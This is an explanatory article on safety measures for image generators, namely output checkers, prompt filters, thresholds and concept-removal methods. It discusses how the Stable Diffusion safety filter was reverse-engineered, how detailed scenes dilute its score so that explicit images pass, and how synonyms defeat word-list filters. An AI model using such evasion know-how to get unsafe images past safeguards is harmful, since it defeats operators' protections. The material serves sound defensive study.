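# Output safety checkers and concept removal in image generators, and what combining them achieves

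## Where a safeguard can act in an image generator

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Much of the research on making these systems safe uses Stable Diffusion, a model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine what it draws) anyone can download. Its makers trained it on more than two billion captioned pictures from the web, without removing those that the dataset's compilers had marked as potentially inappropriate. As one would expect, the model can produce inappropriate images too. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) gave version 1.4 several thousand user-written prompts that seemed likely to produce such images, and 39% of the results counted as inappropriate.

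The operator of an image generator can keep unwanted pictures from users in two ways. An output checker, also called a safety checker, is a classifier that inspects each finished picture and withholds the unwanted ones. Concept removal intervenes in the generator to make it less likely to draw a particular concept, such as nudity, violence, a painter's style or a celebrity's face. The two methods fail for different reasons, which are easier to see by following a request through the generator.

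### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). The "latent" is a compressed form of the image. An encoder network shrinks a picture to a much smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder network turns such a grid back into a picture. At a shrinking factor of 8, a picture 512 pixels square becomes a grid 64 cells square. The model generates images entirely on the small grid, which saves a great deal of computing.

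The text encoder first converts the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). The system then fills the small grid with random noise. The denoiser, the model's main network, estimates the noise in the grid. The system subtracts some of the estimated noise and repeats the process, typically around 50 times. The prompt influences every step through cross-attention layers, which compare each location in the grid with every token and add information mostly from the tokens that match. After the last step, the decoder converts the grid into pixels in a single pass.

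An ordinary output checker runs once, after the decoder has produced a picture to inspect. By then, the operator has already used the computation needed to generate it. A method that acts on the denoiser can change the outcome at each of some fifty steps, but during many of them the image is still mostly noise.

Training teaches the denoiser one skill. Take a captioned picture and compress it to a grid $z_0$. Pick a random step $t$, mix in the amount of random noise $\epsilon$ that belongs to that step, and call the mixture $z_t$. Then have the network guess the noise, given the mixture and the encoded caption $c$. The penalty is the squared distance between the guess and the noise that actually went in, averaged over many draws:

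$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser and $\theta$ its weights. This noise-prediction loss has no term for safety, so the network learns whatever associations the captions and pictures contain. Schramowski and colleagues looked for the training images closest to a neutral phrase about Japanese bodies and found explicit nudity in 90% of them, against an average of 22% across 50 countries. Given a prompt template in which only the country changed, the model generated nudes for Japan more than 75% of the time, against an average of 35%. Many erasure methods keep the form of the noise-prediction loss but change the target, so that a prompt naming the concept produces the noise prediction the model would have made for something harmless.

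The other formula that matters here comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the caption at random some of the time, so that one network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without. At each step of generation it makes both guesses, and the system exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\bigr]$$

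The number $s$ is the guidance scale. (The step $t$ is still an input, but the formula omits it for brevity.) At $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s = 1$ the system uses the prompted guess unchanged, and above 1 it goes past the prompted guess. If, for one cell of the grid, the guess is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, then with $s = 5$ the system uses $0.2 + 5 \times 0.3 = 1.7$. Ho and Salimans write the same formula as $(1+w)$ times the prompted guess minus $w$ times the unprompted one, with $s = 1 + w$. Stronger guidance makes pictures fit the prompt better but reduces their variety, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains.

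The bracketed term in that formula is a direction towards whatever the prompt describes. Guidance-based removal moves the image in the opposite direction for an unwanted concept. The denoiser makes an additional prediction from a written description of the concept, and the system steers away from it. This only adds a term to the formula, so it needs no retraining, but anyone who runs the code can delete that term.

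Newer generators often use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (which way and how fast the grid should move from noise towards an image) instead of the noise. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPSD-Erase* that the difference is smaller than it seems, because both kinds of generator start from noise and repeatedly apply a learned update. The internal layout may matter more. According to *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), the Flux models have no cross-attention and process text and image together in transformer layers, so a removal method that edits cross-attention layers would need changes to work on them.

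### CLIP and cosine similarity

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion comes from CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, and both output vectors in the same space. The encoders learn to match each text in a batch to its image, as training moves the vectors of true pairs together and those of all false pairings apart. A batch of 32,768 pairs has more than a billion false pairings.

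"Together" means a high cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The result ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. Suppose an image has the vector (3, 4), one caption has (4, 3) and another has (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The first caption scores $(3\times4 + 4\times3)/25 = 0.96$, a close match. The second scores $(3\times4 - 4\times3)/25 = 0$, which means it is unrelated to the image. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of coordinates, but the arithmetic is the same.

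CLIP can be used as a classifier with little extra work. It encodes the image and a few descriptions, and the description with the highest score is chosen. Stable Diffusion's own output checker relies on comparisons of this kind, and so does one of the standard tools for measuring whether a safeguard worked. CLIP can therefore be part of the generator, its output checker and the test of both, so something CLIP fails to recognize may go unnoticed in all three.

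### Four places to intervene

The earliest safeguard is to filter the training data. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the developers removed sexual material before they trained the denoiser, but they used a ready-made text encoder that had been trained on unfiltered data. Schramowski and colleagues found that the biased nudity was rarer in that version, but still more common than in version 1.4 with their guidance method switched on. Filtering and guidance together worked best. Even so, they advise against removing all such material from the training set, because guidance can only steer away from something the model recognises, so filtering too thoroughly could make guidance less effective. They had their own guidance method to promote, however, and their combined result suggests that at least this much filtering still left the model able to recognise enough for guidance to work.

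The next place a safeguard can act is the prompt. A prompt filter, which may be a classifier or a word list, checks the user's text before the denoiser starts, so it takes little compute. However, its decision is based only on the text, because the image does not exist yet.

The third place a safeguard can act is the model itself, through concept removal. Guidance-based removal steers each generation without changing the weights. Weight editing, also called concept erasure, permanently changes parameters in the text encoder, in the cross-attention layers or deeper in the denoiser.

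The output checker acts at the last stage, on the finished image. Its advantage is that it judges what the user would receive, but it is separate software, and people switch it off. In 2022 Schramowski and colleagues tested the image site lexica.art with examples they knew Stable Diffusion's checker would withhold, and the site produced the images, apparently without restriction.

An operator can put safeguards at several of these points at once. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 was trained on filtered data and checked both prompts and images, according to *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023), which tested attacks on both online services and downloadable models.

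The same study supplies the usual terms. Detection-based methods filter content through a safety checker. Removal-based methods steer the model away from the content, either by guiding it during generation or by fine-tuning its parameters. Guidance therefore counts as removal, even though the concept returns when the guidance term is taken away. Zheng and colleagues instead classify safeguards by whether they sit outside or inside the released weights, which groups guidance with the checkers.

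| Safeguard | Acts on | Hsu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | the user's text | not clearly placed | outside the weights |
| Guidance-based removal | each denoising step | removal | outside the weights |
| Weight editing | the parameters | removal | inside the weights |
| Output checker | the finished image | detection | outside the weights |

Which division is more useful depends on who holds the model. If the model is hosted, meaning users reach it only through a service, the operator controls every stage and an outside safeguard stays in place. Hsu and colleagues' distinction between catching bad pictures and preventing them is useful there. Users who download a model control every stage themselves, and the only safeguards that come with it are those in the weights. Even those are not permanent. Zheng and colleagues exclude attackers who retrain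 the model from the threats they consider, because retraining can in principle bring an erased concept back.

### Counting failures

The main measure of a safeguard under attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system delivers an unsafe image. If a checker screens the model's output, an unsafe image that it blocks counts as a failed attempt.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on what counts as one attempt. In their basic setting, Hsu and colleagues make one image per prompt. They also report a "union" figure, which counts an original prompt as broken if any of three rewritten versions succeeds. If each version worked 20% of the time, independently of the others, the union rate against the same safeguard would be $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%. Both figures are valid, and a persistent attacker does get several tries, but rates from the two settings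 should not be compared directly.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless images, or harmless prompts, that a safeguard blocks. Most requests to a public service are presumably harmless, so even with a low false positive rate, most of what a safeguard blocks can be harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unsafe, and a checker catches 90 of them with a false positive rate of 5%. It also blocks 495 of the 9,900 harmless images, so about 85% of the images it blocks are harmless.

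### The usual test prompts and the usual judges

The prompts in most of these experiments come from I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues published along with their guidance method. They searched lexica.art, which stores prompts that people wrote for Stable Diffusion, using 26 keywords and phrases, and collected 4,703 distinct prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Few of the prompts look dangerous, and an automatic scorer of toxic language flagged only 1.5% of them. Yet between 34% and 52% of the images that the unprotected model produced were inappropriate, depending on the category, so screening prompts against a word list would do little to prevent such images.

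The prompts in I2P come from a public collection, and nobody tuned them against a safeguard, so a good score shows how a system handles ordinary use, not deliberate attacks. Researchers also use different subsets of I2P. Hsu and colleagues took 95 prompts for which more than half of the images contained nudity, plus 250 for violence, and these subsets are much harder than the full set.

Tens of thousands of images are too many to check by hand, so researchers usually rely on two classifiers to decide which are unsafe. For nudity they use notAI-tech's *NudeNet*, an object detector. It draws a box around each body part it detects and assigns a confidence score and one of 18 labels, which cover faces and feet as well as exposed and covered private parts. Researchers must choose which labels count as unsafe and how much confidence to require. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia,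 while Hsu and colleagues also counted exposed female breasts and anuses, so the same image can be safe in one study and unsafe in the other. A confidence threshold of 0.6 is common and still in use. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) uses it on I2P and reports 646 detections for unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, against 15 for its own method. These figures count body parts, and one image can contain several, so they can't be converted into a share of images.

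*Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) reported that NudeNet also missed between 4.4% and 14.4% of the unsafe images produced by one kind of attack (its false negative rate). The missed images tended to be of poor quality or to show small body parts. An attack that degrades image quality can therefore seem less successful than it was, and the defence more effective.

Q16 is the usual detector for violence, gore and the remaining categories of inappropriate content. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduced it to find offensive images in datasets. Q16 encodes an image with CLIP and measures its cosine similarity to two stored vectors, one for acceptable and one for inappropriate content, then assigns the label of the closer vector. To make these vectors, the researchers encoded ordinary sentences and adjusted the encodings until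 they separated images that 2,716 people had rated as morally good or bad. The best version correctly classified 96% of held-out images from that collection.

Outside that collection, Q16 tends to flag too much, partly because its makers wanted to miss as little as possible and expected a person to review the results. On ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs of objects and animals, it flagged about 40,500 images, including 725 of revolvers but also 554 of ticks and 397 of spiders. Researchers still regularly use it to check generated images. *UnsafeBench* (2024) lists nine earlier works that used it, and *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses it as a second signal alongside NudeNet. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) explains that Q16 is used because NudeNet does not cover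 unsafe content other than nudity.

False alarms limit how low the measured share of inappropriate images can go. With their strongest guidance setting, Schramowski and colleagues reduced the share of I2P images flagged by Q16 or NudeNet from 39% to 9%, and they estimate that the check's false positive rate is itself roughly 9%. They assumed that most of the remaining flags were mistakes, an assumption that favors their own method. If they are right, a safeguard that stopped every inappropriate image would still score about 9% on this test, and two methods that score 8% and 10% may be equally effective.

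## Choosing and setting an output checker

Stable Diffusion's developers added an output checker three days before they released the model to the public in August 2022. Its code is open, but they did not document what it blocks, and they stored the blocked concepts as CLIP vectors without the corresponding words. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the procedure and recovered the list of concepts. The checker is crude by today's standards, but it is still worth studying because each of its failures can be traced to a particular step, and some newer checkers share those steps.

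### How the Stable Diffusion checker decides

CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into a single vector of 768 numbers. The checker computes the cosine similarity between that vector and each of 17 stored vectors, which are CLIP encodings of words and short phrases such as "nude". Every concept has its own threshold, somewhere from 0.18 to 0.22. If the picture scores above the threshold for even one concept, the user gets a black image. (The thresholds look low, but in CLIP a real picture and a caption that fits it usually score only around 0.3.)

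Three further vectors, the "special care" concepts, represent children. A match with one of them lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01, so the checker becomes stricter about nudity when a child seems to be present. The match doesn't block the picture by itself.

Write $v$ for the picture's vector, $c_1, \dots, c_{17}$ for the blocked concepts and $\tau_i$ for their thresholds, and $s_1, s_2, s_3$ for the special care concepts with thresholds $\sigma_j$. The checker blocks the picture if, for at least one $i$,

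$$\cos(v, c_i) > \tau_i - \delta, \qquad \delta = \begin{cases} 0.01 & \text{if } \cos(v, s_j) > \sigma_j \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' appendix swaps the two values of $\delta$. Their main text and the public code match the rule above.

This example uses real thresholds but invented scores. A harmless picture of a family at a swimming pool scores 0.184 for "nude", below the threshold of 0.19, and falls further short of the thresholds for the other 16 concepts, so it would pass on these scores alone. But it also scores 0.225 for "young child", above that concept's threshold of 0.22, so $\delta$ becomes 0.01 and the threshold for "nude" drops to 0.18. The picture's "nude" score is now above the threshold, so the checker blacks out the picture.

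The warning that comes with the black image suggests trying again with a different prompt or seed (the number that fixes the starting noise). This advice is sensible in the case of the family at the pool, but people whose requests deserved blocking also receive it.

### What it misses and what it blocks by mistake

Rando and colleagues encoded long lists of English words with CLIP and compared the results with the stored vectors. They recovered 15 of the 17 blocked concepts exactly, and later found the rest in a little-known repository belonging to LAION, the group that compiled Stable Diffusion's training data. All 17 concern sex or nudity, so the checker doesn't block violence or gore. This is true even when the picture shows a child, because the special care step only tightens thresholds for sexual concepts. The checker also doesn't screen for realistic pictures of real people in invented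 situations.

The developers said they hid the words to spare users explicit text. But people who built products on the model then couldn't tell what was unprotected, and hiding the list did little to stop anyone who wanted it, because the search took about a minute on a rented graphics card.

A second weakness comes from using one vector for the whole picture. If most of a detailed scene is harmless, the vector mostly reflects the harmless part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explicit part would score 0.25 for "nude" on its own, the rest would score 0.10, and the explicit part contributes a third of the vector. The picture then scores about 0.15 and passes easily. CLIP does not literally average the parts of an image, but the effect is similar. For one kind of detailed scene with sexual content, Rando and colleagues found that about half of the images passed.

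They suggest cutting the picture into pieces and checking each one, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight. They don't discuss that cutting raises the risk of a false alarm, since each piece is another chance for one. If the errors were independent, a harmless picture cut into ten pieces, each with a 1% false positive rate, would have a $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or almost 10%, chance of being blocked.

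The checker's false alarms can also depend on who is in the picture. Rando and colleagues generated 15 harmless pictures of a well-known politician jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of them. When they put another politician, an actress, or an unnamed man or woman in the same scene, it blocked none. CLIP apparently places pictures of that one person close to the stored vector for "nsfw". Fifteen pictures are too few to estimate a rate, but the contrast suggests that accidental associations in CLIP's training data affect which images the checker blocks. Some abstract images with no people in them also matched both a special care concept and a blocked one.

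### Classifiers trained on labelled images

One can train a classifier on pictures that people have labelled, instead of comparing a picture with words. *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023) did this with only 800 labelled images. It left CLIP's image encoder unchanged and trained five small classifiers on the vectors the encoder produces, one each for sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political images. In the paper's comparison, the new classifiers classified 90% of the images correctly and caught 78% of the unsafe ones, compared with 75% and 52% for Stable Diffusion's built-in checker.

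Much of that gain must come from coverage, since the built-in checker has no concept for four of the five categories. But separate outputs also let an operator set a strict threshold for sexual images and a loose one for disturbing images, or switch off the political category for a news service. The extra computation is tiny once CLIP has encoded the picture.

The new classifiers still missed more than a fifth of the unsafe images, and they share CLIP's blind spots because they use its vectors. They are also limited to the categories in their training data. *SafeVision* (2025) tested a range of image classifiers on collections that included weapons, cigarettes and self-harm, and reports zero accuracy for some classifiers on content they had not been trained to find.

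### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text, so an operator can state a policy in words and change it without retraining the model. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) switched to a vision-language judge because NudeNet and Q16 miss categories such as propaganda. It gave Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, a list of ten categories and asked whether the image contained any of them, yes or no.

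A bare yes or no leaves the operator no threshold to adjust. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, get around this by reading the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no", $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, before it answers. They convert the two into one number between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 3, then $s$ is about 0.12. By default, the checker blocks any output with $s$ above 0.5, but an operator can change this threshold.

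How well these judges perform depends heavily on the test. *SingGuard* (2026) compares many of them on six collections of images without accompanying text. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same image under several written policies, so that the right answer changes with the policy. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses images that are harmful because of what someone can do with them, such as a forged record or a diagram that makes a dangerous procedure easier to follow.

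| Judge | Average F1, six image collections (*SingGuard*) | F1 on UnsafeBench alone (*SingGuard*) | Accuracy under changing policies (Song and colleagues) | Share of usable-for-harm images caught (Zhu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-4B | 0.91 | 0.80 | – | – |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.86 | 0.84 | 52% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.54 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 0.50 | – | – |
| LlavaGuard | 0.78 | 0.58 | – | 2% |
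| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 51% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 51% | 15% |
| Shieldstral | – | – | – | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 68% | 63% |

The GPT and Gemini models are general-purpose, and the others are dedicated safety models. Newer general-purpose models may do better than those in the table.

F1 combines the precision $p$, which is the share of blocked images that are unsafe, with the detection rate $r$, which is the share of unsafe images that the checker blocks, as $F_1 = 2pr/(p + r)$. An F1 of 0.7 can be barely better than the score from blocking everything. On a test set that is half unsafe, a checker that blocks every image has $p = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A small model called Qwen2.5-VL-3B got nearly the same result on one half of the benchmark by Song and colleagues, with an F1 of 0.66 and an accuracy of 50%.

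The same judge can get very different scores on the same collection. *SingGuard* reports an F1 of 0.84 for GuardReasoner-VL on UnsafeBench, a collection of about 2,000 real and generated test images, while Song and colleagues measured 0.39 for its larger version. For Llama Guard 4, *SingGuard* reports 0.49, and Song and colleagues measured 0.07. The most likely explanation is that the two groups worded the policy and the question differently. If so, a published score reflects both the judge and its instructions. An operator should compare candidates on images from their own generator, using the policy wording they intend to use.

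The main attraction of these judges is that users can write their own policy, but the results are disappointing when policies change. A checker that blocked nothing would score about 50% on the test by Song and colleagues, and the dedicated safety models in the table did hardly better. Of the general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 57% and Gemini 3 Flash 74%, compared with 89% for people. The researchers then trained their own model on pairs of policies that give opposite verdicts on the same image. It reached 78% overall, with 86% on the kinds of policy it had trained on and only 70% on others. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tested five policies and found the same rigidity, with Llama Guard scoring 100 under one and 0 under three others.

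The images in *FVH-Bench* are hard to catch for a different reason. They often contain nothing that looks alarming, and dedicated safety models caught only between 2% and 44% of them. Llama Guard 4's detection rate rose from 15% to 43% when it also received the prompt, which suggests that a checker should be given the prompt as well as the image whenever possible. But the benchmark's prompts clearly state a harmful purpose, so the gain would probably be smaller with users who hide theirs.

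Zhu and colleagues got the best results by splitting the judge's question into parts. For each of five harmful uses, the judge checks separately whether the relevant content is present, whether it would do real harm and whether the picture helps with that harm, then looks for context that makes it harmless. A fixed rule combines the answers. This raised GPT-5.4's detection rate from 63% to 91%, with an average of 1.57 model calls per image. The benchmark is defined by the same five uses as the questions, which gave the method some advantage.

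Independent evidence suggests that the verdict is the least reliable step. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three open vision-language models on 60 pairs of images, each with a safe and an unsafe version. The models wrongly passed unsafe images 78 times in total, and in 61 of those cases the model had correctly answered a question about what the unsafe image showed. Asking the model separate questions about the evidence, then combining the answers with a rule outside the model, reduces reliance on its verdict.

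Speed matters too, because the checker adds to the time users wait for a picture. Song and colleagues measured about 1 second per image for GPT-5.4, 6 seconds for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.16 seconds for their own model, which answers in about five tokens. *SafeVision* reports 0.31 seconds for its checker, with 89% accuracy on simple safe-or-unsafe collections. Writing out a chain of reasoning first is slow and doesn't reliably help. GuardReasoner-VL takes 3.3 seconds, and Song and colleagues found that versions of their model that reasoned first did worse than versions that answered at once. As a compromise, the model in *SingGuard* gives a quick verdict and reasons at length only if its confidence is below a set level.

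### What a prompt filter can and cannot add

The simplest prompt filter is a word list, which fails when users choose other words. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Latent Guard* on sets of prompts that were half safe and half unsafe. A word list classified 81% of prompts correctly when the unsafe ones contained the listed words, but 55% when synonyms replaced those words, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

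Their own filter reuses the generator's text encoder. A small added network compares the encoded prompt with a list of encoded concepts and blocks the prompt if any is close enough, so an operator can add or remove concepts without retraining. It scored 87% with the listed words and 83% with synonyms, but fell to 79% and 70% on two collections from other researchers. The filter takes about a millisecond per prompt, whereas the language model they tested as an alternative took 0.38 seconds. GuardT2I also starts from the encoded prompt, but it uses a language model to turn the encoding back into plain words and then checks those words.

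Even a better prompt filter cannot prevent unsafe images that come from harmless prompts. *Unsafe Diffusion* found that several generators produced unsafe images for between 0.27% and 0.73% of ordinary, harmless captions. In an extreme case, Stable Diffusion tended to draw nudes when a neutral prompt mentioned Japan, and a filter that blocked such prompts would have to block the country's name. A prompt filter also blocks some requests that would have produced acceptable images. Most of the images from the I2P prompts were acceptable, for example, but identifying them requires checking the images themselves.

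### Setting the threshold

Lowering a checker's threshold catches more unsafe images and blocks more harmless ones. To see what a given setting means in practice, the operator needs to know how common unsafe images are. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is unsafe, and the checker has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. Of 100,000 images, 100 are unsafe and the checker blocks 90 of them. It also blocks 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 blocked images, about 8%, are unsafe. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of unsafe images, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate,

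$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

The same checker gives very different results on other mixtures of images. The second and third rows below use the shares that *Unsafe Diffusion* found for harmless captions, and the last row uses the share that Schramowski and colleagues found for I2P.

| Share of images that are unsafe | Unsafe images blocked, per 100,000 | Harmless images blocked, per 100,000 | Share of blocked images that are unsafe |
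|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.27% | 243 | 997 | 20% |
| 0.73% | 657 | 993 | 40% |
| 39% | 35,100 | 610 | 98% |

A checker that is almost never wrong when it blocks an image on a benchmark can thus be wrong nine times out of ten in ordinary service. F1 has the same problem, because precision is part of it. The detection rate and the false positive rate don't depend on how common unsafe images are, so these are the figures to ask a vendor for. (They can still change if the images themselves are of a different kind.)

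A precision of 8% can be acceptable, depending on how much worse it is to deliver an unsafe image than to withhold a harmless one. The useful comparison is between neighbouring settings. Suppose a lower threshold would raise the detection rate from 90% to 95% and the false positive rate from 1% to 3%. Per 100,000 images, at 1 unsafe image in 1,000, the checker would stop 5 more unsafe images and block 1,998 more harmless ones, or about 400 for each extra unsafe image stopped. Few operators would accept that trade-off for mild nudity on a site for adult artists, but they surely should for sexual images of children. The threshold should therefore depend on the type of content, which is the sound idea behind the special care step in Stable Diffusion's checker and a reason to prefer checkers with a separate score for each category.

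To find the threshold for a chosen false positive rate, an operator can score, say, 10,000 harmless images from their own generator and sort them by score. A threshold just below the 100th-highest score gives a false positive rate of 1%, and one just below the 10th-highest gives 0.1%. Before setting the threshold, someone has to check the highest-scoring images by hand and remove any unsafe ones. If 1 image in 1,000 is unsafe, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten unsafe images, which would probably get the highest scores and push the 0.1% threshold far too high. Measuring the detection rate requires a separate set of images known to be unsafe.

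Small samples can make a checker's false positive rate look lower than it is. In *FVH-Bench*, GPT-5.4 flagged none of 200 harmless images, so its measured false positive rate is zero. But a checker with a true rate of 1.5% would also flag none of 200 harmless images about 5% of the time, since $0.985^{200} \approx 0.05$, so this result doesn't rule out a rate higher than the 1% in the example above. As a rule of thumb, if a checker flags none of $n$ harmless images, its true rate is probably below $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless images with no false alarms.

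Default thresholds may also be unsuitable. Even if a checker like *Shieldstral* gave exactly the right probabilities on a test set where half the images are unsafe, a score of 0.5 would not mean an even chance in a service where 1 in 1,000 is unsafe. The odds that any image is unsafe start out 999 times lower there, so an image would need a score of 0.999 to be as likely as not to be unsafe.

When no single threshold is acceptable, a second check on the blocked images can help. In the first example, the checker flags only about 1% of all images, few enough to send to a slower judge or a person. If the second judge also had a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, and its errors were independent of the checker's, it would confirm 81 of the 90 unsafe images and only about 10 of the 999 harmless ones. Precision would rise from 8% to 89%, while overall detection would fall from 90%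 to 81%. Real judges tend to make mistakes on some of the same images, so the gain in precision would be smaller. The operator can recover some of the lost detection by lowering the first threshold, since a false alarm at that stage now leads to a second check instead of a withheld image.

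## Removing a concept from the model

Concept removal changes what the generator draws, which leaves less for an output checker to catch. Methods range from light ones that add a term to the guidance formula to heavy ones that retrain part of the model against a simulated attacker.

### Steering away from a concept

The simplest method is a negative prompt, a description of what should not appear. Ordinary guidance starts from the unprompted noise prediction and moves towards the prompted one, and past it. With a negative prompt $n$, the system starts from the prediction for $n$ instead:

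$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, n) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, n)\bigr]$$

Each step then moves away from $n$ and towards the user's prompt $c$. This takes no extra computation, since one prediction replaces another. But it affects every request, including harmless ones, and users lose a tool they rely on for their own purposes.

Safe Latent Diffusion, the guidance method of Schramowski and colleagues, is more selective. It keeps the unprompted prediction, makes a third one for the unwanted concept, and subtracts a safety term $\gamma$:

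$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma\bigr], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, n) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\bigr]$$

The weight $\mu$ has a separate value for every number in the grid. Where the prompted prediction exceeds the concept's prediction by a threshold $\lambda$ or more, $\mu$ is zero, so nothing changes there. Elsewhere, $\mu$ is the gap between the two predictions times a safety scale, capped at 1. (The printed formula has a maximum where the accompanying text describes a cap.) A warm-up period delays the steering for some steps so that the composition can form first, and a momentum term strengthens corrections that keep pointing in the same direction.

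The four published settings change all of these together. The last three columns give the share of images from the I2P prompts that Q16 or NudeNet flagged.

| Setting | Warm-up steps (of about 50) | Safety scale | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum | All categories | Violence | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | – | – | 39% | 43% | 35% |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 36% | 23% |
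| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 23% | 14% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 17% | 9% |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% | 14% | 6% |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | – | 18% | 24% | 12% |

The weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but leaves severe injuries. For prompts that lead to nudity, the medium setting tends to add something like a bikini, and the strong and max settings something closer to a dress. At max, $\mu$ is 1 almost everywhere, and without momentum the formula reduces to $\epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,n)]$. This is nearly the negative-prompt formula, and Schramowski and colleagues note that the two methods often change images to a similar degree.

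People who compared the pictures rated the steered version as good as the original or better about 63% of the time at every setting. But FID, a common automatic measure of how far the statistics of a set of generated images lie from those of a reference set (lower is better), worsened from 14.4 without protection to 18.8 at the max setting. Another group later measured 25.3 at max.

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, make the amount of steering depend on how much of the concept seems to be present. At each step their method compares two squared distances:

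$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,n)\rVert^2$$

Suppose that for one number in the grid the unprompted prediction is 0.2, the prompted one is 0.5 and the concept's is 0.6. The result is $0.09 - 0.01 = 0.08$, which is positive, so the request is heading towards the concept. If the concept's prediction were −0.3, the result would be $0.09 - 0.64 = -0.55$. The method adds up these results over the steps and steers only when the total passes a threshold, by an amount proportional to the excess. A harmless request can therefore go through almost unchanged.

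### Training the steering into the weights

Anyone who runs the code can delete a guidance term. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduces Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which avoids this problem by training the model to behave as if the guidance were always on.

They begin with the distribution of images that they want. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $\theta$ the new ones, $c$ the concept and $\eta$ the strength of the erasure:

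$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The more clearly an image $x$ shows the concept, the larger the denominator and the rarer the image. By Bayes' rule, $P(c \mid x) = P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to $x$ removes $P(c)$, which doesn't depend on the image:

$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta_0}(x) - \eta\,\bigl[\nabla \log P_{\theta_0}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta_0}(x)\bigr]$$

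Each gradient is the direction in which to change an image to make it more probable. Apart from sign and scale, a denoiser's noise prediction is an estimate of this direction, so noise predictions can take the place of the gradients. The right-hand side becomes the training target, and the loss is the squared distance from it, written out here as in *FlowErase-RL* (2026):

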